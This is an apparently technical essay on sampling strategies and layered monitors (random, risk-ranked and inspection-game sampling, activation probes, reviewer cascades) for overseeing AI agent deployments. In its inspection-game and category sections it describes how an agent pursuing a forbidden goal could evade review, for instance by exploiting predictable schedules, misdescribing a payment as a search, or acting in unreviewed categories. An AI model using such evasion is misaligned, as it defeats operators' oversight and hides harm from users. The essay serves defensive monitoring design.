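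Operators can also sample bursts (unbroken stretches of a session), all sessions of selected agents, or all activity in randomly selected hours. The next table compares these options at a sampling rate of 20 percent. Each session has 40 actions, each burst has 8, and the monitor detects any violation whose actions are all sampled.

| Unit sampled | Three events in a row | Three events spread across a session | One event in each of two sessions, by the same agent on different days | One event by each of two agents in the same minute |
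|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single events | 0.8% | 0.8% | 4% | 4% |
| One burst per session | 16% | 0% if they span more than 8 actions | 4% | 4% |
| Whole sessions | 20% | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| All sessions of selected agents | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Everything in selected hours | About 20% | Up to 20%, less if the session runs past the hour | 4% | About 20% |

Larger units keep related events together, but they give the monitor fewer separate chances to catch an agent. Suppose an agent makes ten unauthorised payments, each recognisable from a single event, and the monitor samples at a rate of 20 percent. If all ten payments are in one session, session sampling catches the agent at most 20 percent of the time, because the monitor sees either all the payments or none of them. Event sampling gives the monitor ten chances and, at 80 percent sensitivity, catches at least one payment 82.5 percent of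 the time. If the payments are in ten different sessions, session sampling catches at least one just as often.

An operator could also sample by agent, for example by selecting 20 percent of agents and reviewing everything they do for a month. If an agent outside that group commits one violation a day, the operator will miss all 30. A fresh random sample of sessions every day would catch at least one with probability 99.5 percent. Sampling by agent is worthwhile mainly when agents keep files or memory between sessions, because a violation can then begin on one day and end on another. Even then, the operator can redraw the selection every week so that the same agents don't remain unreviewed.

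The units also differ in how much compute they require. Event sampling can require more than its small unit suggests, because a reviewer usually needs to know what happened before an event to judge it. In a session of 40 actions with 1,000 tokens each, the text up to and including a random action averages 20,500 tokens. A reviewer that examines 8 random actions, each with its full history, reads an average of 164,000 tokens, about four times as many as if it had read the whole session once. Caching removes most of the repetition, but the reviewer still has to read as far as the last sampled action, which on average is around action 36. The operator would use nearly as much compute as reviewing every session in full, but get verdicts on only a fifth of the actions.

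Sampling single events suits checks that need no context, while whole sessions are usually better for a reviewer. Sampling by the hour can show what several agents were doing at once, but the compute it requires depends on how busy the selected hours are.

### Sampling the first event and following it

A monitor can sometimes get the detection rate of session sampling without examining whole sessions. *PACER* (Bond, Coons and McKinley, 2010) showed how to do this for data races, in which two threads (parallel strands of one program) use the same variable, at least one changes it, and nothing in the program determines which goes first. Because a race involves two accesses, sampling 3 percent of accesses catches only 0.03², or 0.09 percent, of races.

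PACER turns on full monitoring for randomly chosen periods. It records each variable access during these periods and checks later accesses for conflicts, even after full monitoring is turned off. Only the first access has to fall in a monitored period, so PACER reports a race with probability r, the sampling rate, instead of r². To save memory, it discards the record of an access once a later one means that the first can no longer be part of a race it would report.

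Bond and colleagues proved this guarantee and tested it on four Java programs, using 50 to 500 runs at each sampling rate. They measured accuracy on 80 races that had each occurred in at least half of 50 fully monitored runs. Detection rates were close to the sampling rates, and at 1 percent the monitor missed only one of the 80 races completely. The test doesn't show how well the method works on rare races, because measuring that would have taken far more runs. If a race occurs in 2 percent of runs and the monitor samples at 1 percent, it reports the race once in 5,000 runs on average.

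Sampling saved less time than the sampling rate suggests. PACER added 86 percent to running time at a 3 percent rate, 52 percent at 1 percent and 33 percent when it sampled nothing at all. Much of the added time went to work that PACER does even when it isn't sampling, including constantly tracking how threads coordinate. Monitoring agents should add less of this work, because the surrounding software usually records their tool calls anyway.

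An operator could apply the same idea by selecting 20 percent of the customer files that agents open and following each one through the rest of its session. The three-step leak would then be visible 20 percent of the time, as with session sampling. If a rule can recognise the file by its name, the operator has enough compute to follow every file. Sampling helps when following a file takes a lot of compute, for example when a reviewer has to check every later message for the file's contents. The proportional guarantee then weakens, because it relies on recognising the later event exactly. PACER can detect that two accesses used the same variable, but a reviewer may not recognise a customer's details after the agent has summarised them.

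### Following sampled memory in production

Google and other companies have used sampling of this kind for years. C and C++ programs request blocks of memory and later release them. Common bugs include using a block after releasing it and writing past its end, and attackers often exploit both. Trail of Bits' *Use GWP-ASan to detect exploits in production environments* (2025) puts the overhead of AddressSanitizer, the standard tool for catching these bugs during testing, at two to four times, which is too much for live systems.

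GWP-ASan instead selects a tiny random share of memory blocks. It places each one between two inaccessible areas of memory and makes the block itself inaccessible after the program releases it. If the program tries to use inaccessible memory, the processor raises a fault and the tool reports where the program requested, released and misused the block. As with PACER, chance affects only which blocks the tool selects. It can catch misuse of a selected block at any later time, unless it has had to reuse the space. At default settings, it uses about 40 kibibytes of extra memory per process (one running copy of a program), according to LLVM's *GWP-ASan* documentation.

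*GWP-ASan* (Serebryany, Denton and colleagues, 2023) reports results from several years of use. Google's server teams fixed more than 300 bugs found this way in 2019 and more than 550 in 2023, with no detectable effect on performance. Apple's version led to 1,438 fixes between April 2021 and September 2023. In Chrome, 80 percent of the 271 bugs the tool found had not yet appeared in any other crash report.

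The companies chose different units to suit their systems. Android turns the tool on in 1 of every 128 process launches and then guards at most 16 blocks at a time, because phones have little spare memory. Sampling processes also means that a faulty program doesn't crash every time a user opens it. The version in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, selects at most one block every 100 milliseconds by default. This caps the number of samples however busy the machine is, but each block is less likely to be selected at busy times. An operator who reviews a fixed number of agent sessions per minute faces the same trade-off.

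Despite these successes, Serebryany and colleagues say that GWP-ASan is not a defence against attacks, because it is very unlikely to catch any single misuse. It finds bugs that happen often but misses most others. About half of the bugs it found at Google appeared in only one report, and the team suspects that many more occur too rarely for it to have found them.

Three conditions make such a low sampling rate useful: the same bug occurs on many machines, one report usually has enough detail to find the cause, and one fix protects every user. A large agent deployment can meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, since a session may show what an agent did without showing why. The third depends on the fault. If a misleading tool description causes agents to mail files to the wrong people, correcting it helps in every later session. But if an agent followed instructions hidden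 in a web page, blocking that page may do little about the next one. Sampling can find recurring faults, but it is a poor way to stop individual harms, because fixing a fault does not recover money an agent has already sent.

### Events a monitor must not skip

Sampling can also cause false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks that no agent deletes a file before approval, but samples only 20 percent of events. It would miss the approval for about 80 percent of the properly approved deletions it samples, and would wrongly report them as violations.

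Bodden, Hendren and colleagues dealt with this problem in Java programs in *Collaborative runtime verification with tracematches* (2007). One of their rules requires a program to check that a list has another item before taking one. A monitor that records two items being taken but misses the check in between will report a violation that never happened. They therefore divided the events monitored for each rule into groups. Each group contains events that could together form a violation, along with every event that could show there was none. Each user's copy of the program monitors one group. The monitors can miss violations, but any violation they report is real.

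They tested five combinations of programs and rules, and full monitoring added between 12.5 and 471 percent to running time. Dividing the work helped most when no group added much more time than the rest. In one program, 56 of 742 groups added more than 5 percent, the level that the team understood large companies would accept. In two other combinations, a single group accounted for most of the added time, so the users who received it would have gained little.

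For such cases, Bodden and colleagues switched monitoring on and off over time. During the off periods, the monitor stopped looking for new violations but kept watching for events that would rule out possible violations it was already tracking. Otherwise, it could have raised a false alarm after switching back on. They also lengthened the periods as the program ran, so that slow violations were more likely to fit inside one. Overhead fell as the monitor spent less time on. The team measured only running time, so the study doesn't show how many violations the divided monitors would have caught.

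The lesson about false alarms applies directly to agents and is easy to follow. Approvals are rare and short, so an operator can record all of them and sample other events. Dividing the rules between users helps less with a reviewer, because most of the compute goes to reading the session. Asking the reviewer about one policy instead of five saves only a few tokens of instructions and answers. Dividing the rules does help an operator who runs five separate reviewers, one per policy. Sending each session to just one of them cuts compute by about four fifths and gives each policy a sampling rate of 20 percent.

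Operators can also choose which parts of a rule to check. In *Reducing the Cost of Path Property Monitoring Through Sampling*, Dwyer, Diep and Elbaum (2008) combined several rules about sequences of events into one, then broke it into simpler properties, each a condition that a violation has to meet. A monitor can use the known relationships between these properties to select a set that fits its budget. In a preliminary study of a widely used Java library, this method controlled overhead and detected more violations than alternative techniques.

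A program can break a rule down in this way only if the rule is stated exactly in terms of events, which is possible for rules about an agent's tool calls. It isn't possible for an instruction to a reviewer such as "flag anything that would embarrass the customer", because nobody can list the events that every violation must contain.

### A sample that doesn't grow with the activity

At a fixed sampling rate, a monitor's work grows with the amount of activity. Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues, in *Dynamic Race Detection With O(1) Samples* (2023), asked whether a monitor could examine a fixed number of events however long a program runs and still offer a guarantee. Their method checks randomly chosen bursts of a program's record for data races. The operator chooses two numbers. The first, ε, is the share of events that someone would have to change to make the record free of races. The second,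 δ, is the acceptable chance of missing every race in a record at least that far from clean. The formulas are

number of bursts = 15 ln(1/δ) / (2ε)

length of each burst = 4(4T + 2h) / ε

where T is the number of threads and h is the largest number of locks (devices that let one thread at a time use something) held at once. Neither formula contains the length of the record.

The proof shows that a long record this far from clean must contain races in many places, and that many of these races fit inside a short burst. A random burst therefore contains a race with probability at least 2ε/15. As in the argument for k independent violations, the chance that no burst contains a race is at most (1 − 2ε/15) raised to the number of bursts, which is less than δ.

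A fixed sample can still be large. With the values used in the experiments, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the method takes about 1,727 bursts. If 4T + 2h is 70, as it was for 12 of the test records, each burst has 28,000 events. The sample is then up to 48 million events, about a third of the median test record but under 2 percent of the longest, which had 2.8 billion.

Al Thokair and colleagues ran the method 50 times on each of 149 records. It often found races even in records far too close to clean for the guarantee to cover, including some with about one race warning per 10 million events. The method cannot detect a race whose two accesses are too far apart to fit in one burst. In 29 records, fewer than 5 percent of races were close enough to fit. The method still found at least one race in 84 percent of runs on these records, since a few close pairs were usually enough. It never found one in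 the single record that had no close pairs.

An agent deployment rarely meets the guarantee's main condition. If one session in 10,000 contains a violation, the record is almost clean and the theorem promises nothing at ε = 0.01. Related events may also be too far apart to fit in one burst. Operators can avoid the second problem by sampling whole sessions, which also gives a simpler version of the result. If a share p of sessions contains a violation, a random sample of about

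ln(1/δ) / (ps)

sessions catches at least one with probability 1 − δ. At 80 percent sensitivity and δ = 0.1, the operator needs 288 sessions if one in 100 contains a violation and about 28,800 if one in 10,000 does. These numbers are the same for a deployment with 100,000 sessions a day and one with 6.4 million. A fixed budget can therefore continue to detect that a fault is common as the deployment grows, although it catches a shrinking share of the individual violations.

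### Checking at fixed intervals

The methods so far save compute by leaving some activity unexamined. A time-triggered monitor can examine everything, but it runs only at set intervals. *Methods for Reducing Monitoring Overhead in Runtime Verification* (Wu, 2013) contrasts it with the usual event-triggered monitor, which runs after every relevant event. A burst of events can suddenly make an event-triggered monitor take so much time that the program misses a strict deadline. A time-triggered monitor interrupts the program on a predictable schedule.

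The program stores events in a buffer, and the monitor reads them all at its next check. If the monitor looked only at the program's current state, it would miss anything that began and ended between two checks. For example, an agent could create a public link to a private file and remove it a minute later, and a check every ten minutes would probably miss it. A longer interval means fewer interruptions but more stored events and a longer wait before the monitor detects a violation.

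Choosing the fewest places in a program's code at which to store events is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Wu tested three faster, approximate methods and found that using them made little difference to memory use or running time. The monitor may also wake up when nothing has happened. *Path-aware Time-triggered Runtime Verification* proposes adjusting the interval between checks to the program's behaviour to avoid wasted ones. Wu proposes a hybrid monitor that can switch between checking at intervals and checking after each event. In his experiments, its schedules were usually at least as efficient as either mode alone.

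Agents meet the main requirement, a complete buffer, if the software around them records every event in order. Storage is rarely a constraint. At four bytes per token, a 40,000-token session takes up 160 kilobytes, so 100,000 such sessions a day would fill 16 gigabytes. Delay matters more. Checking less often saves compute because the reviewer rereads the session fewer times, but it also lengthens the delay, so the operator has to weigh the two. While an agent waits an hour for a slow tool, the operator can skip the checks because the record contains nothing new.

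Agents that work together need coordinated checks. *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (Bartocci, 2013) studies small connected computers, each with its own monitor, and points out that the monitors have to sample at consistent times to combine their observations. The schedule has to allow for the time messages and checks take. Suppose one agent approves a deletion at 12:05 and another carries it out at 12:06. A monitor that has read the first agent's record up to 12:00 and the second's up to 12:10 will find a deletion without an approval. The operator can avoid this false alarm by having the monitor judge events only up to the latest time both records cover.

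## Choosing which events to examine

Uniform sampling gives every session the same chance of review, but operators usually know that some sessions could do more damage than others. An agent that can send payments poses more risk than one that can only search public web pages. By reviewing risky sessions more often, an operator can catch several times as many violations on the same budget, if it has judged the risks correctly.

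### Harm caught per unit of compute

An operator can rank kinds of session by the harm it expects to catch with each unit of compute:

value per unit of compute = p × s × h / k

Here p is the share of sessions of that kind that contain a violation, s is the reviewer's sensitivity, h is the harm that the operator can still prevent or undo after a catch, and k is the compute per review. The operator reviews every session of the highest-ranked kind, then moves to the next, until the budget runs out. If the estimates are right, no other plan prevents or undoes more harm on average.

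Suppose agents have write access (they can change data) in 10,000 of the example deployment's 100,000 daily sessions, and these sessions contain 8 of the 10 daily violations. The reviewer uses 0.1 units per session and has a sensitivity of 80 percent.

| | Sessions with write access | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Violations a day | 8 | 2 |
| Violations caught per 1,000 units of compute | 6.4 | 0.18 |

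Uniform sampling spreads the 20,000 daily reviews over all sessions and catches 1.6 violations a day. If the operator instead reviews all 10,000 sessions with write access and uses the other 10,000 reviews on a ninth of the remaining sessions, it catches 6.6 a day, with 6.4 from the sessions with write access and 0.2 from the others.

If all ten violations were in sessions without write access, the second plan would catch only 0.9 a day. But the operator's estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. If w of the ten violations are in sessions with write access, the plan catches 0.89 + 0.71w a day, which equals the uniform plan's 1.6 when w is 1. Sessions with write access make up a tenth of all sessions, so the plan does better than uniform sampling whenever they contain more than a tenth of the violations.

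Differences in harm can reverse the ranking. A unit of compute catches 36 times as many violations in sessions with write access as in sessions without it, so sessions without write access should be examined first only if a violation in them does more than 36 times as much harm. That could be true if the violations with write access are misfiled documents and the others are leaks of medical records.

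### Skipping events without losing a verdict

Ranking misses some violations. In *Selective Monitoring*, Grigore and Kiefer (2018) studied the stricter problem of how few events a monitor can look at and still reach every verdict it would have reached by watching them all.

They model the program as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Every move produces an event, and an automaton like the one for the deletion rule checks the sequence of events. An observation policy determines, based on what the monitor has observed so far, whether it observes the next event. When the monitor skips an event, it still detects that an event occurred, but not which one.

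Grigore and Kiefer call a policy feasible if it reaches a verdict with the same probability as a monitor that observes every event. They look for the feasible policy that makes the fewest observations on average. Their central concept is confusion, a state in which the monitor might never reach a verdict even if it observes every event from then on. They prove that a feasible policy must observe any event if skipping it would cause confusion.

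To illustrate this with the deletion rule, suppose a simple program can run in only two ways:

| Event | Run with approval | Run without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open ticket | Open ticket |
| 2 | Read file | Read file |
| 3 | Approval | Deletion |
| 4 | Deletion | Close ticket |
| 5 | Close ticket | Idle |
| 6 and later | Idle | Idle |

A monitor that observes every event from the start reaches its verdict at the third event, after three observations. It could instead use one observation, by skipping the first four events and looking only at the fifth. If the program is closing the ticket at that point, there was an approval, and if it is idle, there wasn't. If the monitor skipped the fifth event as well, it could not tell the two runs apart, because they look the same from then on. The best policy is therefore to skip events until skipping the next one would put the verdict in doubt,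 and to observe that one.

Grigore and Kiefer prove that such waiting is optimal when each event identifies the state the program has moved to, a case they call non-hidden. Looking earlier then gains nothing that a later look would miss. At every point in the run, the waiting monitor has made no more observations than any other feasible monitor. If the two have made equally many, the waiting monitor has at most as many possibilities left to rule out as the other. In some states a monitor could postpone its next look forever, so the policy sets a maximum wait, which must be long enough for the proof to hold.

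A computer can work out this policy in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the program and the rule. To find the policy, the operator has to know which events can follow which in the chain, but not the exact probabilities.

The problem is much harder if one event could come from several states. Grigore and Kiefer prove that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether feasible policies can bring the expected number of observations below three. This is true even for systems where watching everything always eventually leads to a verdict. An operator could still find a policy that saves some observations, but no general method can show how close it is to the best one.

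To estimate the savings in real programs, Grigore and Kiefer analysed about 80,000 methods (named blocks of code) from 11 open-source Java projects. They used the rule that a program must check that a list has another item before taking one. In more than 90 percent of cases, Facebook's code analyser Infer could determine whether the method followed the rule before the program ran, so the monitor didn't need to observe anything. In the remaining 2,693 cases, the best policy needed about half as many observations as a monitor that observed every event until it reached a verdict. The saving varied widely between cases.

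Grigore and Kiefer calculated these figures from models of the programs, with transition probabilities drawn at random, and did not time any running monitors. Their measure of overhead also leaves out delay. In the table's second run, the program deletes the file at event 3 and the waiting monitor detects this at event 5, so this policy can't block the deletion.

### Which case agents resemble

A tool call shows what an AI agent did, but the agent's next step is hard to predict from that call alone because it also depends on everything the agent has read and on the model's internal activity. After the same "read file" call, one agent may write a summary and another may email the file to a stranger.

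A language model can follow almost any tool call with any other, so treating the latest call as the agent's state gives an operator little help in choosing which events to skip. If every event can follow every other event, a skipped event might have been an unapproved deletion, and nothing later would reveal it. The best policy is then to examine every event until the monitor reaches a verdict, which saves no compute before that point.

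Limiting what an agent can do through the software around it can save some compute. If the deletion tool stays locked until a ticket is open, the monitor can ignore everything before the ticket. If an agent has no deletion tool at all, the operator can finish checking the deletion rule before the session starts, as Infer did for most of the Java methods. Checking permissions in advance is probably the most useful lesson for agents, because the monitor can then skip whole sessions for a given rule. Halving the observations matters less, because rule checks already take very little compute and the method doesn't apply to reviewers.

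### Concentrating on rarely run code

Even without a guarantee, a monitor can choose events using a good guess about where violations occur. Marino, Musuvathi and Narayanasamy (2008), in *Effective Sampling for Lightweight Data-Race Detection*, guessed that data races in well-tested programs occur mostly in code that a thread rarely runs. Developers have probably already found the harmful races in frequently run code, and any races that remain there are likely to be harmless.

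Their tool makes two copies of each function in a program. Both copies record the operations that coordinate threads, because missing one could cause a false report, but only one copy also records every memory access. The tool runs that copy every time at first, then lowers the sampling rate each time it samples the function, until the rate reaches a lower limit. It keeps separate counts for each thread, because a function that has run a million times in one thread may be running for the first time in another.

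In tests on several Microsoft programs, the tool found more than 75 percent of races while recording under 5 percent of memory accesses. *LiteRace*, a later version of the work, adds the Apache web server and the Firefox browser to the tests and reports finding more than 70 percent of races while recording under 2 percent of accesses. Sampling accesses independently at 2 percent would catch only 0.04 percent of races.

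An operator could apply the same idea to combinations of agent, tool and type of task. Suppose the example deployment has 500 such combinations, each with at least 20 sessions a day. Reviewing the first 20 sessions of each uses 10,000 reviews, and the other 10,000 reviews cover about 11 percent of the remaining sessions. The operator then reviews every session of a combination that has only 20 a day, and about 11 percent of the sessions of one that has 10,000.

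The guess is less reliable for agents than for Java or C programs. A well-tested function runs the same instructions each time, but an agent that reads its inbox every morning receives new text, which may contain planted instructions even if the task has run safely many times. A model update can also change behaviour in every task at once, so the operator should reset the counts and return to high sampling rates after each update.

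### Looking where the answer is least certain

A monitor can also choose observations that reduce its uncertainty about the state of the system. *Markov Chain Monitoring* (Chaudhari, Mathioudakis and Terzi, 2018) studies this for items moving through a network, such as shared bicycles between docks. Given the number of items at each point and the probability of each move, its methods choose at most k points to observe to minimize the expected uncertainty about the rest.

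They measure uncertainty by variance. If an item moves to a point with probability p, it contributes p(1 − p) to the uncertainty there. Trying every set of k points takes too long on a large network, so they add one point at a time, always the one that reduces the uncertainty most. This greedy method chose the same points as an exhaustive search in most of the experiments where they could compare the two, though they also constructed cases where it did not.

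Minimising variance is the wrong target for violations unless the operator also weights the results by harm. If an agent saves half its reports as spreadsheets and half as text files, the format contributes 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, to the variance. A leak that happens once in 10,000 sessions contributes about 0.0001. A monitor that minimised variance would therefore give the harmless choice of format 2,500 times as much weight as the leak.

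Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, choose observations to help find the source of a failure among several cooperating agents. They borrow their model from manufacturing, where an error at one station affects the parts that reach later stations. They group an agent system's messages and tool calls into stages, such as retrieval, reasoning and final answer, and describe each stage k with two equations:

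xₖ = Fₖxₖ₋₁ + Bₖuₖ + Hₖzₖ + noise

yₖ = Cₖxₖ + noise

The hidden state x carries variation from one stage to the next. For each stage, u is the information it receives, z is a fault that begins there, and y is what a monitor can measure from its output. The matrices F, B, H and C specify how strongly each part affects the next. In one illustration, F carries 90 percent of a retrieval error into the reasoning stage.

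The method multiplies these matrices to predict how a fault in any stage would show up in each later output. It then chooses a limited number of outputs that together make the possible faults easiest to tell apart. Suppose one agent searches the web and another writes code from the results. The final answer alone may not show which agent made a mistake, so observing the search results helps. Observing a second output that carries the same error adds little information.

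On failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a lead agent directs several others, the method located faults as accurately when observing 10 percent of stages as when observing all of them. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, it needed to observe a larger share. Even when observing every stage, it identified the exact faulty step in only 39.3 percent of Magentic-One cases and 37.5 percent of BFCL cases. The best of three ways of prompting the language model GPT-5.5 identified the step in 31.5 and 16.5 percent of cases, respectively.

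More observation sometimes made the results worse. In a third set of runs, the outputs of two agents obscured the signs of the fault, and hiding either agent's outputs improved accuracy. The larger limitation for an operator is that Zhang and colleagues start with runs they know have failed. Their method can reduce the resources an investigation needs, but it doesn't show which stages to watch to discover a violation.

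### Learning from earlier checks

A monitoring system can also learn which checks are worth making. Guan and Legunsen found that almost all monitors in Java tests are redundant. Kim, Dutta and Legunsen (2025), in *Faster Runtime Verification during Testing via Feedback Guided Selective Monitoring*, use this redundancy to train a tool called Valg as it runs. They treat the choice of whether to create a monitor as a two-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must learn by trial which of two slot machines pays more. Valg gets a reward when a monitor checks a new sequence of events and a penalty when it repeats an old one.

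On 64 open-source projects, Valg ran up to 20.2 times as fast as JavaMOP. It found 99.6 percent of the violations that full monitoring found, although with default settings it checked only 76.7 percent of the distinct sequences of events. Tuning the settings raised this to 95.1 percent with little loss of speed, and the tuned settings continued to work well on later versions of the same code.

Agent sessions offer a weaker signal to learn from. Two runs of a Java program can produce the same sequence of method calls, but two agent sessions rarely contain the same text, so a tool would need a measure of similarity to identify repeats. It could instead use each violation found as a reward, but violations are rare. If the example deployment had 50 equally risky categories of session and sampled them all at 20 percent, it would catch one violation per category about every 31 days.

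OpenAI's LASER system combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers, simple models that estimate a probability, to find conversations worth evaluating. The classifiers work on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Once the embeddings exist, a classifier can score a conversation with very little compute, so the reasoning model only has to read a selection. Based on its full name, Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively, LASER appears to use each round of results to guide the next.

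Any selector trained on earlier verdicts gives higher scores to sessions that resemble violations the reviewer has already recognised. It may give a new kind of violation a low score, in which case the reviewer never sees the violation and the selector is never trained on it.

Users' reactions can provide evidence that doesn't depend on earlier verdicts. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models at OpenAI to find and diagnose unknown failures from the way users respond. An operator could prioritize sessions in which a user objects, undoes the agent's work or repeats a request. This works only if the user notices the problem. A customer whose records went to a stranger may never find out, and an agent that runs overnight has no user present to object.

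### When the watched party responds

Everything so far assumes that the operator's choice of which events to examine doesn't affect how often violations occur. But a person who wants to misuse an agent, or an agent pursuing a forbidden goal, may respond to that choice. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game and have used the model to study problems such as arms control and tax audits.

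In the simplest version, the operator decides whether to review a session and the watched party decides whether to commit a violation. If the operator always reviewed, the watched party would have no reason to commit violations, and the reviews would find nothing. If the operator then stopped reviewing, the watched party would have a reason to commit them again. Neither choice is stable, so each side has to randomise. With a fixed schedule, such as reviewing every fifth session, the chance of catching a violation can be zero if the watched party knows which sessions will be reviewed. A random 20 percent sample has a 16 percent chance of catching it, even if the watched party knows the rate.

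Suppose the watched party gains g from an uncaught violation and loses f if caught. Its expected gain is (1 − rs)g − rsf, which falls to zero when

r = g / (s(g + f))

At a 20 percent sampling rate and 80 percent sensitivity, a violation has no expected benefit only if the loss from being caught is at least 5.25 times the gain. A user who would lose a valuable account might meet this condition. If the monitored party has nothing to lose, the formula requires a sampling rate of 125 percent, so no amount of sampling can deter violations and reviews can only limit the damage.

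The operator also has to be indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing, or it would always choose the better option. This happens when the share of sessions with a violation is k/(sh). If a review takes 0.1 units and catching a violation is worth 1,000 units, that share is 0.1/(0.8 × 1,000), or 1 in 8,000. In this equilibrium, a harsher penalty reduces the number of reviews the operator needs, but not the number of violations. To reduce violations, the operator has to make reviews more sensitive or make them use less compute.

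With several categories of session, the watched party can also choose where to commit a violation. If it wants to do as much harm as possible, it picks the category i with the highest expected undetected harm, hᵢ(1 − rᵢsᵢ). The operator should therefore move reviews towards that category until another becomes equally attractive. At the best set of rates, every category that the operator reviews only in part has the same expected undetected harm, V, so

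rᵢ = (1 − V/hᵢ) / sᵢ

The operator lowers V until the rates use up the budget. The formula omits the past frequency of violations because the watched party can change that frequency at will.

Suppose a violation does 10 units of harm in a session with write access and 8 units in any other session. The next table compares three ways to use the 20,000 daily reviews. Its last column assumes the original ten violations a day, unaffected by the review rates.

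| Plan | Review rate, write access | Review rate, other sessions | Undetected harm per violation, write access | Undetected harm per violation, other sessions | Non-responsive violations caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 20% | 8.4 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Write access first | 100% | 11.1% | 2.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Equal undetected harm | 39.3% | 17.9% | 6.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 |

The third plan gives the best protection against someone who knows the review rates, with a worst case of 6.9 units of undetected harm. But reviewing sessions with write access first has a worst case only 6 percent higher, at 7.3, and catches more than twice as many of the violations that don't respond to the rates. With these numbers, the third plan makes sense only if the operator expects many deliberate violations. The comparison would change if the budget were too small to leave any reviews for the other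 sessions.

### A minimum rate for every category

Halving the example deployment's budget leaves 10,000 reviews a day. The ranking rule would then assign all of them to sessions with write access, where they would catch 6.4 violations a day. The other 90,000 sessions would receive no reviews, so anyone who knew the plan could commit a violation there without risk of review. Reviews would also never reveal a new fault in those sessions.

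Reviewing a minimum of 2 percent of the other sessions, chosen at random, uses 1,800 reviews. The remaining 8,200 cover 82 percent of sessions with write access, and the operator catches 5.3 violations a day instead of 6.4. If a new fault then causes ten violations a day in the other sessions, and the reviewer still detects 80 percent of violations in the sessions it reviews, the operator has a 68 percent chance of catching at least one within a week and a 99 percent chance within 30 days, compared with no chance in either period without the minimum rate.

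The minimum rate has only a 1.6 percent chance of catching a single deliberate violation. Its main benefit is that it can correct the operator's beliefs. An operator who stops reviewing a category because it seems safe also stops collecting the evidence that could prove otherwise. Sheahan points out that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, so a clean record in pre-release testing can't justify a rate of zero. Marino and colleagues also set a minimum sampling rate, so that even the most frequently run code had some chance of revealing a race.

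In the inspection game, the operator can leave a category unexamined only if the greatest possible harm in it is below V. A watched party that wants to do as much harm as possible then has no reason to choose that category, and the formula for rᵢ gives zero or less. To use this exception, the operator needs a firm upper limit on the harm. Permissions can provide one, for example if an agent can read only public pages and can't send anything out, but a record of good behaviour can't. For most other categories the limit is a guess, and a small random sample protects the operator if the guess is too low.

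Operators have to define event categories by facts the agent can't change. If the review rate depends on the agent's own description of its task, the agent could lower its chance of review by describing a payment as a search. Permissions set by the operator and tool calls recorded by the surrounding software are harder to misrepresent. The random draw should also come from a source the agent can't read or influence, since a sample the agent can predict gives no more protection than a fixed schedule.

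## Cheap checks on everything, costly review of a few

Permissions let an operator rank sessions without reading them, but two agents with the same permissions can behave very differently. Layered monitoring ranks sessions by what happened in them. A monitor that uses little compute examines every session and passes the most suspicious ones to a monitor that uses more, which may do the same. Most of the compute then goes to sessions that look suspicious. If the first monitor misses a violation, the later ones may never examine it.

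### What a probe reads

For a company that runs its own models, the cheapest first layer is usually an activation probe. As a language model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x values are the activations, the w values are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

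The probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds very little work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe is harder than running one. The labels usually apply to a whole session, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose an agent makes 30 harmless tool calls and then leaks a file. Ordinary training would penalise low scores on the first 30 calls because the session is labelled harmful, so the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores. Cunningham and colleagues give the most weight in training to the tokens the probe scores highest, so low scores elsewhere are barely penalised. They also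 average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single high score doesn't raise an alarm. The two changes together worked better than either alone.

The operator then sets a threshold, and every session that scores above it goes to the next layer. To pass on 5 percent of sessions, the operator can run the probe on a recent batch, sort the sessions by their highest score and place the threshold just below the top 5 percent.

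### The cost and catch of three layers

Suppose the example deployment's probe flags 5 percent of sessions and catches 90 percent of violations. Reviewers read the 5,000 flagged sessions and a random 5 percent of the rest. They flag 80 percent of the sessions they read that contain violations and 1 percent of those that don't. Investigating agents then examine the sessions the reviewers flag.

| Monitor | Sessions examined | Units used | Violations examined | Violations flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
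|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 4,991 |
| Reviewer, on sessions the probe flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 9 | 7.2 | 50 |
| Reviewer, on a random 5 percent of the rest | 4,750 | 475 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 47 |
| Investigating agent | 105 | 105 | 7.24 | | |

The checks and reviews together use about 1,180 units of compute a day, an overhead of 1.2 percent, and about 7.2 of the ten daily violations reach an investigator. Random review finds 1.6 violations a day using the full 2 percent budget.

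To calculate the cost for other settings, let f be the share of sessions the probe flags, q the share of unflagged sessions the operator reviews at random, and g the share of all sessions the reviewer flags. The k values are the units each monitor uses per session, in the order probe, reviewer and investigator:

overhead = k₁ + (f + q(1 − f))k₂ + gk₃

If the probe's sensitivity is s₁ and the reviewer's is s₂, the share of violations that reach an investigator is

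S = s₂(s₁ + q(1 − s₁))

which is 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), or 72.4 percent. Without the random reviews, q is zero and S is simply s₁s₂. Even a perfect reviewer would then catch no more than 90 percent of violations, because it would never receive the other 10 percent. Each further layer that can clear a session also multiplies S by its own sensitivity. Three layers in a row that each catch 90 percent catch 73 percent together. Adding a layer at the end of the chain therefore removes false alarms, but it can't recover a violation that an earlier layer dropped.

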